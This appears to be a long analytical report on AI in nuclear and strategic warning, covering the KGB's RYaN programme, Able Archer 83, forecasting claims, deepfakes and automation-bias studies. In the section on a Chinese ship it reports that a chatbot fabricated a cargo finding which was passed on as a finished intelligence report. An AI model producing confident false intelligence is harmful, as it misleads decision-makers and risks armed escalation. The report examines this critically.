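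A fair test would run the new software beside the existing system on the same live data, without showing its output to commanders. Evaluators would set both to detect the same share of real launches, using launches that the engineers had kept out of the training data, and then compare how many false alarms each produced. They would check whether the confidence scores matched how often the software was right, and count how often both systems made the same mistake. They would also feed in decoys, jamming and a simulated attack that leaks into the live data. No results from such a test appear to be public.

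A trial could measure how often the common errors occur within months, since crews deal with thousands of tracks a month. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the software detects at least 99 per cent of launches would take longer, because it would have to detect about 300 in a row. No trial could show with the same confidence that the most serious false alarms occur on fewer than one day in 10,000, because the software would have to run for about 82 years without producing one. Engineers can, however, cause faults deliberately and see whether the other checks fail at the same time.

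## False warnings about an adversary's intentions

A crew can learn within half an hour whether a hot spot on its screen was an attacking missile, but whether a government meant to attack may stay unknown for decades. Leaders bluff, postpone plans and change their minds, and some have not yet decided what to do when their forces start to move. Judging intentions is therefore harder for software than detecting launches, and developers have far fewer known answers to check its judgments against.

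### RYaN and its indicators

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, told a conference of his officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence were to work together to detect these preparations, in a programme called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Soviet leaders remembered the German surprise attack of 1941. They also expected that the Pershing II missiles the United States planned to base in West Germany from late 1983 would cut their tactical warning to a few minutes, so they wanted strategic warning to compensate.

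Much of what historians know about the programme comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence. He and the historian Christopher Andrew published many of the orders he received in *Instructions from the Centre* (1991). Moscow asked the London office to count lit windows and parked cars at government buildings, in and out of working hours, and to watch the movements of senior officials. It also asked for the price paid to blood donors, apparently unaware that British donors are unpaid. By late 1984 the KGB's East German partners had a catalogue of 292 indicators, covering politics, the armed forces, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy.

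Many of these signs would precede a real attack, but most also have harmless causes. If each of the 292 had a 5 per cent chance of appearing in a given month for a harmless reason, about 15 would appear in an ordinary month. A military exercise or a distant crisis can also produce several signs at once by filling car parks, keeping offices lit and moving officials around. Suppose ten signs are each three times as likely before an attack as at other times. A computer that treated them as independent would multiply the odds of attack by about 59,000 (3¹⁰). If a single exercise had caused all ten, they would provide no more evidence than one sign, so the odds should only triple.

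The KGB had a computer model that compared Soviet power with American power. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990) gives the fullest public description of it. This top-secret study, most of which was declassified in 2015, was written by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews intelligence work for the US president. According to the board, the model had about 40,000 weighted elements, based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. It expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Soviet experts considered 60 percent safe and 70 percent better. The score in 1984 was 45 percent. At 40 percent, the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior, and the KGB and the military would tell the political leadership that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

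The RYaN score measured Soviet weakness. To infer American intentions from it, a Soviet leader had to assume that the United States would attack once it was strong enough, but RYaN was supposed to find out whether that was true. The score could fall towards 40 without any change in American behaviour if the Soviet economy fell behind. KGB officers abroad gathered data for the model and looked for signs of an imminent attack, but the public descriptions do not explain how a sign such as a lit window in London would have affected the score, if at all.

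### What Moscow asked for, it received

The London office had to report on the indicators every two weeks. Gordievsky recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They sent alarming details anyway, because Moscow had asked for them and an officer who found nothing could look idle. Moscow took the details as confirmation of its fears and asked for more. Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, wrote in his memoirs that he considered the work a burdensome waste of time but could not question the order.

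Every officer in this chain could have passed on accurate observations and still misled the leadership, because the officers left out their own disbelief. Moscow received the count of lit windows but not the opinion of the man who had counted them, who thought they meant nothing. Better sensors would have made the counts more accurate without adding that opinion. Software trained on the reports would have learned from a record that the demand for such reports had already biased.

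Gordievsky is the main source for this account, and he had his own reasons to stress the danger he had helped to expose. The East German files support his account of the programme's existence and indicators. They also suggest that RYaN grew slowly, since the catalogue of 292 indicators dates from a year after the most famous alarm the programme is supposed to have caused.

### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the procedures for moving from conventional to nuclear war in Europe. Few troops were in the field. The 1983 version used new message formats and took imaginary forces through every stage of alert. It came six weeks after Petrov's false alarm and just before the first Pershing II missiles were due.

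Soviet forces reacted in ways that American intelligence had not seen during earlier exercises. According to the advisory board, they suspended most military flights for about a week, apparently to keep aircraft available for combat, and raised the readiness of nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland. Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe at the time, added in a 1989 letter that fighter-bomber regiments in East Germany had orders to arm one squadron each with nuclear bombs. On the night of 8 November, by Gordievsky's account, Moscow sent its offices in Western Europe an urgent telegram about an alert at American bases. No such alert existed. The telegram said the alert might be a response to the recent bombing of US marines in Beirut, and hinted that it might instead be the start of preparations for a first strike.

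Perroots saw some of the Soviet activity and advised his commander not to raise American readiness. The board thought he had acted correctly on instinct, without knowing how serious the situation might be. It concluded that the United States may have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" without meaning to. Horowitz and colleagues call this danger inadvertent escalation, in which a state deliberately does something without knowing that it crosses the other side's red line. They distinguish it from accidental escalation, which is caused by a malfunction, human error or a state's poor control of its own forces.

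The board criticized American analysts as harshly as Soviet ones. Working without a computer model, the Americans had concluded in a formal intelligence estimate in May 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict, and that much of the alarm was propaganda meant to turn Western opinion against the new missiles. The board considered this far too confident. In its view, each side had misjudged the other's intentions within a few months.

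Several historians think the board exaggerated. Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) uses Warsaw Pact archives to argue that Soviet commanders knew Able Archer was an exercise, followed it closely, and took limited precautions. Miles adds that RYaN was barely working in 1983. Mark Kramer found no sign in Soviet leadership records that the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, discussed the exercise as a threat. Vojtech Mastny's *How Able Was "Able Archer"?* (2009) also doubts that war was close. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior officer on the General Staff in 1983, did not remember Able Archer by name when a journalist asked him about it in 1990. Rainer Rupp, an East German agent inside NATO headquarters, later said he had reported that NATO was not preparing to attack.

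There is good evidence that some air units went on an unusual alert, but only weak evidence that Soviet leaders expected an attack that week. No known document shows that RYaN's indicators or its computer score caused the alert. Commanders who knew an exercise was under way might still have armed some aircraft, since an exercise is also good cover for an attack. The case is therefore milder than its reputation suggests, but it is still an example of Phua's sequence, in which one side's routine activity leads the other to take precautions. If Rupp's account is true, his report also provided information that counting lit windows could not, because he had access to people who would have known about a plan to attack.

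### A Chinese ship, spring 2026

In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported on CNN on 18 September that American forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran. According to an intelligence report, the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

According to the Israeli news site Ynet, US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii had produced some reporting on the ship's cargo manifest. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about it, and the chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft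 were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and found the mistake.

This account relies entirely on CNN's unnamed sources. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* shows that these sources do not all vouch for the same claims.

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Forces moved to intercept the ship | Four unnamed sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the unnamed sources |
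| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | Unnamed sources' own judgement |
| Which chatbot the analyst used, and whether it was commercial | Unknown |
| What the ship was carrying | Unknown; CNN could not establish it |
| The ship's name and the date | Not public |
| Who checked the report, and what made them check | Unknown |

The claim about a war is the weakest. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* points out that too little is public to say whether boarding the ship would have led to a clash. China might have only protested, or it might have sent warships to escort the next vessel. It is also unclear how far up the chain of command the error went, or whether anyone with authority to order the boarding had yet done so.

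The Pentagon and the Hawaii command did not answer CNN's questions, and no official account appears to have followed by late October 2026. Three senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate with unrestricted access. Their letter, as quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, cites "a public report" and refers to a "potential" AI hallucination, meaning a false but plausible output. Senators on the intelligence and armed services committees can receive classified briefings, which gives their concern some weight, but the letter does not confirm what happened. It also says the Hawaii command distributed the false report, but in Ynet's version the command supplied only the reporting about the manifest. Two members of the House, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, later mentioned the ship in a letter to President Trump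 about his use of chatbots, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. They also relied on public reports and asked for a briefing by 11 November.

The nearest thing to official evidence is about the Pentagon's AI projects in general. GAO, Congress's auditor, surveyed officials on ten of the more than 300 projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the department's responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts. These findings make a lapse like the one CNN described more plausible, though they don't directly concern the ship.

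### How the standard format hid the chatbot

The chatbot was wrong about what was in the ship's hold, which inspectors could have checked. The error mattered because it led to a conclusion about intentions, which are harder to check. It implied that somebody was moving nuclear weapons parts, with the help of a Chinese vessel, during a war that Washington justified by Iran's nuclear ambitions.

The second use of AI probably did more harm than the first. A person reading a chatbot's answer knows where it came from and can discount it. Chip.pl's *Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (2026) argues that the next reader, who receives a standard intelligence report, has less reason to do so, because an analyst appears to have examined the claim and put it in the proper form. The Polish site calls this a laundering of authority. Shanahan warned in 2025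 that unlabelled output from a language model might reach nuclear planners through conventional assessments. If CNN's sources are right, much the same thing happened a few months later, one level below nuclear planning.

The format may also have made one error look like agreement between two sources. If the chatbot misread the manifest and then interpreted the intercepted signals in that light, its conclusion rested on a single mistake. But a reader who saw that it drew on both open sources and intercepts might think each confirmed the other, as radar confirms infrared. No public information shows whether the chatbot made its error this way.

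The alarm of June 1980 is a close parallel. Command posts received false numbers in a message laid out like a real attack warning, but their officers had separate satellite and radar data to compare it with. A planner reading a finished report normally sees only the conclusion and a description of its sources. To check further, someone has to ask for the original manifest, and in this case officials apparently did so only when the operation was close.

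Standard formats help readers find the main judgement quickly, and American analytic standards require analysts to describe their sources and say how sure they are. A report that followed those standards honestly would have disclosed the use of the chatbot. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs crisis simulations at Stanford, says that bad intelligence officers never questioned where their data came from, with or without AI, but that AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see the data's origin. This fits the institutional view that the fault predates AI, but the software also lets one careless analyst produce a document that used to require several people, any of whom might have noticed the error.

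Speed also contributed. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI increases the pressure on analysts to publish quickly, and that younger analysts may trust it more readily, a tendency called automation bias. "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," one source said. Officials also said no single set of rules governs how analysts must verify AI output before commanders act on it. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through, or whether the analyst knew of the mistake.

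In both the ship case and RYaN, a report moved up the chain without any sign that it was doubtful. KGB officers withheld their doubts because Moscow did not want to hear them. In the ship case, the reader needed to doubt the finding but had no cue to do so. The kind of provenance record the Defense Innovation Unit wants would help only if it stayed attached when somebody copied the finding into a new document.

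### Can software forecast an attack?

The most thorough public case for using AI in strategic warning is *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a joint report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, and the Alan Turing Institute in London. The report argues that AI could give governments more time to prevent or prepare for crises, chiefly by tracking indicators of conflict more accurately and by setting out possible outcomes immediately after a shock.

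Balakrishnan and colleagues write that a company called Rhombus Power used AI to make "reportedly accurate" predictions of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and cite a news article. They do not give the forecasts, their dates, or how many other invasions the software predicted that never happened. They also conclude that no current AI system can reliably and consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints, so they do not treat the Ukraine forecast as proof of a general ability.

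One correct forecast is weak evidence that a system is accurate. If one system had given the invasion an 80 per cent chance and another had given it 40 per cent, the invasion would count as evidence for the first system over the second by only two to one. A company that had forecast many wars could also choose which success to advertise.

The invasion of Ukraine is also weak evidence for the value of warning software, because human analysts predicted it too. American and British officials warned of it for months. French intelligence saw the same troops but thought an attack unlikely, because conquering Ukraine would do Russia so much damage. France's chief of defence staff, General Thierry Burkhard, later admitted that the Americans had been right. The services disagreed about what Vladimir Putin intended. The French were arguably right about the damage, but they wrongly expected it to deter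 him, and a model built on the assumption that leaders avoid ruinous wars would have made the same mistake.

The same report cites the US military's Raven Sentry, which forecast Taliban attacks in Afghanistan, as its other success. *How America Built an AI Tool to Predict Taliban Attacks* (The Economist, 2024) put its accuracy at about 70 per cent, similar to that of human analysts. This is better evidence, because insurgents attacked often enough for engineers to train and test the software. But nobody doubted that the Taliban intended to attack, so Raven Sentry had to estimate only when and where. Whether China will use force against Taiwan at all is a different question, and there are no past cases of it to learn from.

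Balakrishnan and colleagues note that data on wars are scarce and inconsistent, and that leaders can be impulsive, opportunistic or deceptive in ways that even good secret intelligence does not reveal. To address these obstacles they propose, among other things, putting numbers on leaders' intentions, grievances and biases. The KGB tried something similar, and its experience suggests that such numbers can make an assumption look like a measurement. Their safer recommendation is that analysts treat a model's output as one data point to compare with others, not as finished intelligence. The analyst in the ship case seems to have treated the output as finished intelligence.

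AI models have improved a great deal since April 2025, and a current one may well interpret diplomatic statements or troop movements better than anything the report reviewed. A more capable model would still be limited by the shortage of examples. A more basic limit is that even the best intelligence cannot reveal a decision a leader has not made.

Later company claims have the same weakness as the one about Ukraine. A Chinese firm, MizarVision, advertises that it tracked the American build-up before the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, "months in advance". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the firm does not disclose where its data come from. Even if the claim is true, tracking the ships did not amount to predicting the raid, because the build-up could have ended as a show of force. Newspapers had also reported the build-up for months.

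### Fabricated video and audio

The chatbot produced its error by itself, but an adversary or a third party could also supply false evidence on purpose. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025), an article in Foreign Affairs, describes two deepfakes (convincing video, images or audio made or altered with AI). In a 2022 video, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, seemed to tell Ukrainians to lay down their weapons, and in a 2023 fake, Putin seemed to declare full mobilisation. According to the article, a fake might persuade a leader that a first strike was under way, or cause AI-supported intelligence software to report a mobilisation that was not happening.

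Neither example came close to that. Zelensky denied the video the same day, and the Kremlin disowned the broadcast. Infrared satellites detect heat, which a fake video cannot produce, so a video could hardly create a tactical warning by itself. But it could make a crew or a president more willing to believe one by creating a false impression of a crisis.

Strategic warning is easier to corrupt because more of its evidence consists of pictures, speech and reports. Some software that sorts this evidence takes it directly from social media. Primer AI, a company described in Fortune (2024), offered to detect "emerging signals of breaking events" on Twitter, Telegram, Reddit and Discord, and listed two unnamed intelligence agencies as customers. Its executives said the software could separate fact from fiction. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence,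 warns that the technology could reduce the intelligence value of open sources.

The possibility of forgery makes real videos weaker evidence of an attack. If there is a one in ten chance that somebody would fabricate a video of missile launchers leaving their shelters in a crisis, even a clear, real video can multiply the odds of an attack by at most ten (a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.1). Fifty accounts reposting it add no evidence, but software that counted posts could treat them as fifty witnesses. Analysts can recover some certainty by checking the scene against satellite images from the same hour, which a forger would find much harder to alter.

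Fakes can also lead to missed warnings. Once analysts know that anyone can fabricate a mobilisation video, they have a defensible reason to dismiss a real one. The colonel who called Hamas's plan imaginary in 2023 did so without that reason, and the next officer in his position will also be able to say that the evidence may be fake.

### What record of forecasts would settle the question?

Testing whether software judges intentions well requires a record of every forecast, not just a company's list of successes. Each forecast would need a date and a probability, and would have to be given to an outsider before the outcome was known. It would also have to name an event precisely enough for a stranger to tell whether it had happened, such as one country's troops crossing another's border within 90 days. The record would have to cover quiet months and build-ups that did not lead to an attack.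 The most informative comparisons are between troop movements that looked alike. Russia massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and sent many of them home, then massed them again and invaded in February 2022. Rhombus Power's forecasts for both periods would be better evidence of its software's ability than statements that it predicted the invasion.

Accuracy would be a misleading score because attacks are rare. If ten of 1,000 forecasts concern attacks that take place, software that never warns is right 99 per cent of the time. Software that catches eight of the ten and raises two false alarms is right 99.6 per cent of the time, a small difference for a much more useful system. Forecasters therefore use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 for an attack, 0 for none). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always gave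 a 1 per cent chance of attack would score 0.0099. The useful software would score 0.0036, nearly two-thirds lower, if it gave an 80 per cent chance of attack in each of its ten warnings and zero in every other forecast.

Twenty warnings, each given with 80 per cent probability, would be enough to tell well-calibrated software from a coin toss. About 16 of the software's warnings should prove correct, while coin tosses would get 15 or more right only about once in 50 attempts. But major attacks by one state on another are so rare that collecting 20 genuine warnings could take decades. Evaluators would have to include raids, missile tests and partial mobilisations, and could not be certain that skill at predicting those carried over to a nuclear attack. Political scientists have run open contests of this kind between models that forecast conflict in Africa, so the method is practical.

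Such a record would still score events, not intentions. When an expected attack does not come, the leader may never have intended it, or may have been deterred by the response to the warning. Governments do know the intentions behind their own exercises and deployments. NATO could give software and a separate team of analysts only what an outsider could have seen of several dozen past allied movements, and ask both what each movement was for. The cases would have to be unpublished, because a language model trained on published history would already have the answer for cases such as Able Archer. Phua and Lin would have to modify their position on intentions if the software distinguished exercises from real preparations better than the analysts did, while the advocates would have to modify theirs if it only described the movements in more detail. Either result would be better evidence about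 NATO's habits than about Moscow's or Beijing's, and testing Russian or Chinese movements would require those countries to open their files.

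## Whether people trust machine warnings by the right amount

Accurate warning software improves a decision only if its users give its output the right weight. They can give it too much, which is called automation bias, or too little, which is called algorithm aversion. Shanahan expects automation bias in a nuclear crisis. The evidence on both comes from fatal air defence accidents and from experiments in which people received advice from a machine.

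### How trust goes wrong

Psychologists distinguish two forms of automation bias. An error of commission is acting on a machine's wrong advice, as the analyst in the Chinese ship case apparently did. A warning crew would make this error if it endorsed a false attack warning because the software issued it. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. A crew would make this error if the software classified a real missile as clutter and the crew then overlooked a radar track that showed it.

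Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick produced both errors in a laboratory flight simulation, described in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Some participants had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. These participants missed events that it failed to point out, and they followed its wrong recommendations when other instruments, which were always correct, contradicted them. Participants without the computer did better.

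People seem more likely to over-rely on a machine when it is reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Checking less is partly sensible, because checking takes effort and rarely finds a mistake when the machine is nearly always right. It becomes a bias when people check less than the machine's remaining errors justify.

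People can be better off with a more accurate machine even if it makes them less careful. Suppose a program's error rate falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and its users relax and catch only 10 per cent of its errors instead of 60 per cent. Uncaught errors still fall from 2 per cent of cases to 0.9 per cent. This is a fair argument for the accuracy view when errors are common and each does limited harm. It is weaker for nuclear warning, where a crew may have to catch a single error after years of correct output.

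Seeing a machine make a mistake can also lead people to trust it too little. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including some wrong ones, became less willing to rely on it than on a human forecaster, even when they had seen it do better. A crew might therefore trust its software too much for years, then too little in the weeks after a false alarm.

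To judge whether people trust a machine by the right amount, an experimenter has to know how accurate the machine is, how accurate the person would be alone, and how common the event is. Counting how often people overrule the machine is not enough. If an alarm on a quiet day means a 1 per cent chance of attack, a crew that disbelieves 99 alarms out of 100 may be weighing the evidence correctly.

### An aircraft identification test in nine countries

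In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people respond to advice on a simple military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples covered only urban adults.

Participants had to identify a pictured aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds, in which they learned whether their answers were right. In the next ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, and a feature was partly or fully hidden. In most of these rounds, they then received advice from a supposed team member and could keep or change their answer.

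The experimenters randomly varied three things: whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing and training, and whether the advice was right or wrong. This made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants got no advice and could not change their answers.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They did so most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was still in testing, they preferred the AI to the human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect even an unfinished algorithm to do better than a half-trained person.

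Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that people with a modest background in AI were more likely to change their answers on an AI's advice than people with the least or the most. They combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. In their model, the chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent for people at the bottom of the index, 25 per cent for those with a modest background and 16 per cent for those at the top. They compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. If the pattern holds for officers, a short introduction to AI could make them more trusting without making them better at judging when to trust.

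But changing an answer can be the right choice. Four of the eight kinds of advice were right, and many participants had good reason to doubt themselves, since the average practice score was 2.65 out of five, barely better than guessing. The accuracy results are stronger evidence that a background in AI helps. Among people who had done poorly in practice, those with the most AI background used the advice correctly nearly 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for those with the least.

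### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The researchers thought officers might rely on a machine more because they are used to acting fast, or might be more careful because of their training.

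| | Public (702) | Cadets (236) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer after advice, all rounds with advice | 23% | 14% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when the advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The figures for wrong advice come only from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The 9.0 and 3.9 per cent figures understate the danger because they also count trials in which the AI's advice was right. When the AI was wrong, it misled about one in five young members of the public and one in 12 cadets. The cadets' rate is based on only 20 mistakes, so its margin of error is wide (4.4 to 12.1 per cent), but it does not overlap with the public's (15.0 to 21.3 per cent).

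Skill could also explain the gap. A person who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, while a cadet who got 77 per cent right in practice has reason to stick to an answer. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and AI background, and the gap remained. In the same analysis, people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice. Something about the cadets made them less likely to follow it, but the study does not show that it was their knowledge of AI.

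The cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was said to be and hardly at all to whether it was an AI. The figures here come from a separate measure of switching, which gives rates about half as high as those in the table. The cadets changed 8.5 per cent of their answers for a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent for one still in testing. The rates for an AI and a human were 6.5 and 6.1 per cent, too close to tell apart. Neither difference was statistically significant among the public.

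Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' preference for "well-tested" advisers as a sign of well-judged trust, and outside the experiment that preference would be sensible. But the experimenters made these advisers wrong as often as the others, so the cadets were responding to a claim about testing rather than a record of accuracy. A warning crew that did the same would depend on the honesty of whoever described the software, and the public claims for FORGE's sensitivity come from the company that built the system.

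The study also reports high rates of algorithm aversion, 45.1 per cent for the public and 44.4 per cent for the cadets, although the researchers had expected less aversion among cadets. These figures are probably inflated. Under the study's design, the 702 members of the public would have received AI advice in about 1,560 of the easier rounds, close to the 1,592 trials counted, so the total seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the first answer. Because the researchers counted advice as followed only when someone switched to it, a person who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues also caution that the measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

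### How far the cadets' result carries

The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so some of the cadets' caution could be due to the later date. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft is no easier than it was, and that the average person still knows little about AI. Their reply answers the concern that the task changed, but not the concern that people became warier of AI advice. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and by 2025 many people had seen a chatbot make a confident mistake. Cadets were much less inclined than the public to agree that AI is more accurate than people, but that could reflect either the later date or a difference between the two groups.

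The two groups also differed in nationality, since the public came from nine countries, and the adjusted comparison does not account for this. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, for a small course credit. West Point selects its students as well as training them, so even a perfect comparison would not show that the training caused the difference. Testing cadets when they arrive and again when they graduate would separate the effects of selection and training.

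Cadets are students, whereas an officer in a warning centre has years of experience with one system. That experience might teach the officer the system's faults, or it might lead to the relaxed attention that Lyell and Coiera describe. In 2025, Paul Lushenko published an experiment on trust in AI within the US military. Kahn and colleagues summarise his work as finding that some military groups trust AI in principle but take a conservative view of its proper use. Participants judged descriptions of systems whose features varied at random (a conjoint design), so the experiment measures what people say they would trust, and they may behave differently when an alarm sounds.

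The experiment differs from a nuclear alarm most in its task. Cadets could check a wing shape against a guide in seconds, but no guide shows what a first strike looks like. The AI was wrong about half the time, so the test is weak evidence of how people would respond to a machine that errs once in several years. The test also did not measure errors of omission. Each cadet answered alone, while warning crews talk to one another and to other command posts.

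The software may differ from that used in the aircraft test as much as the task does. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn that conversing with products built on large language models encourages users to treat them as human companions and ask for help with work outside their tested range. Participants in the aircraft test could not make that mistake because they had only one question to answer, with two possible answers.

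### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can select and fire at targets automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew (Fox News, *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*). In another incident, a Patriot system wrongly tracked an American fighter, and the pilot attacked its radar. The batteries also destroyed eight or nine Iraqi missiles by the official count, so about one in five of the objects they shot down was a friendly aircraft.

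According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry into the Tornado, the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms.

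The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, reviewed the Patriot system's performance in the war. MIT Technology Review quotes its finding that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the system. According to SpaceNews, the board concluded that Patriots had too much autonomy, that the equipment for telling friend from foe performed poorly, and that the forces could not combine Patriot radar data with data from other sensors.

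An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track all the aircraft around them had "atrophied". Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* calls the main human failing a loss of effective control, meaning that the operators no longer really decided whether to fire.

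The crews in the shootdowns did roughly what their training and procedures required, though people often cite the incidents as examples of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues distinguish bias in the operator's mind from organisational rules that require more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants. The shootdowns fit the second description. A test of individual cadets would not detect this problem, because the Army might have recruited officers with excellent judgement and then taught them not to use it.

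The crews also had little to check the machine's classification against. In June 1980, officers at Strategic Air Command distrusted the numbers on their screens because they received satellite and radar data by another route. A Patriot crew that received no outside data and no reply from the aircraft had only the classification on its own display. More scepticism would have given that crew a reason to hesitate, but no way to check the classification within a minute. Hesitating would also have been risky, because a real missile of that kind would have hit the radar.

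### The USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, then the most advanced air defence system at sea. Kahn and colleagues use the case to illustrate algorithm aversion. In their account, Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification.

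In the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, which was a matter for human judgement. The system collected accurate data, which showed the aircraft climbing steadily and sending only a transponder code of the kind civilian aircraft use, but the crew believed it was a descending Iranian F-14 fighter.

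The belief that the airliner was an F-14 began with a machine reading that somebody accepted too readily. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that Iran's air force also used. The identification officer pointed his equipment at the aircraft as it left the runway and picked up, only once, a military code associated with F-14s. But the device kept querying the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away, so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground.

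From then on, the crew trusted one another more than their consoles. A petty officer kept calling out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. The captain's chief adviser on air defence passed this on as fact, although his own console would have shown the aircraft climbing. He told investigators that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Navy doctors who studied the case called the petty officer's error "scenario fulfillment", in which someone under stress unconsciously distorts information to fit what he expects.

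Cox (2018) explains the mistake differently in *The Fog of War*, a later naval account. Cox says the computer had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to an American jet descending far away, so when the captain asked about the old number, he got accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. The official timeline records an operator briefly calling up that number, for an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, but the inquiry's conclusions do not attribute the reports of descent to this. If Cox is right, the designers of the numbering system share the fault. Either way, checking the airliner's own altitude would have exposed the mistake.

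Senior officers disagreed about how much the mistake mattered. Crowe doubted that one reading would have changed the captain's mind, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered the ship's warnings. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". The investigating officer concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in the ship's computer.

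Commander David Carlson of the nearby USS *Sides* correctly judged from the aircraft's climb and lack of fighter radar signals that it was an airliner. According to Cox, he did not share this assessment because he assumed that the *Vincennes*, with its better radar, had better information. Carlson put too much trust in a system whose display he could not see and which the *Vincennes* crew was disregarding.

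The *Vincennes* crew accepted a machine's reading when it suggested an attack and neglected other readings that did not, so neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion alone describes the case well. The crew had been warned of a possible Iranian attack that weekend and were already in a battle, and their expectations seem to have determined which evidence they believed. According to the inquiry, about seven minutes passed between detecting the aircraft and firing, close to the time a president would have to deliberate in Blair's timeline, but the captain had less than one minute for the final decision.

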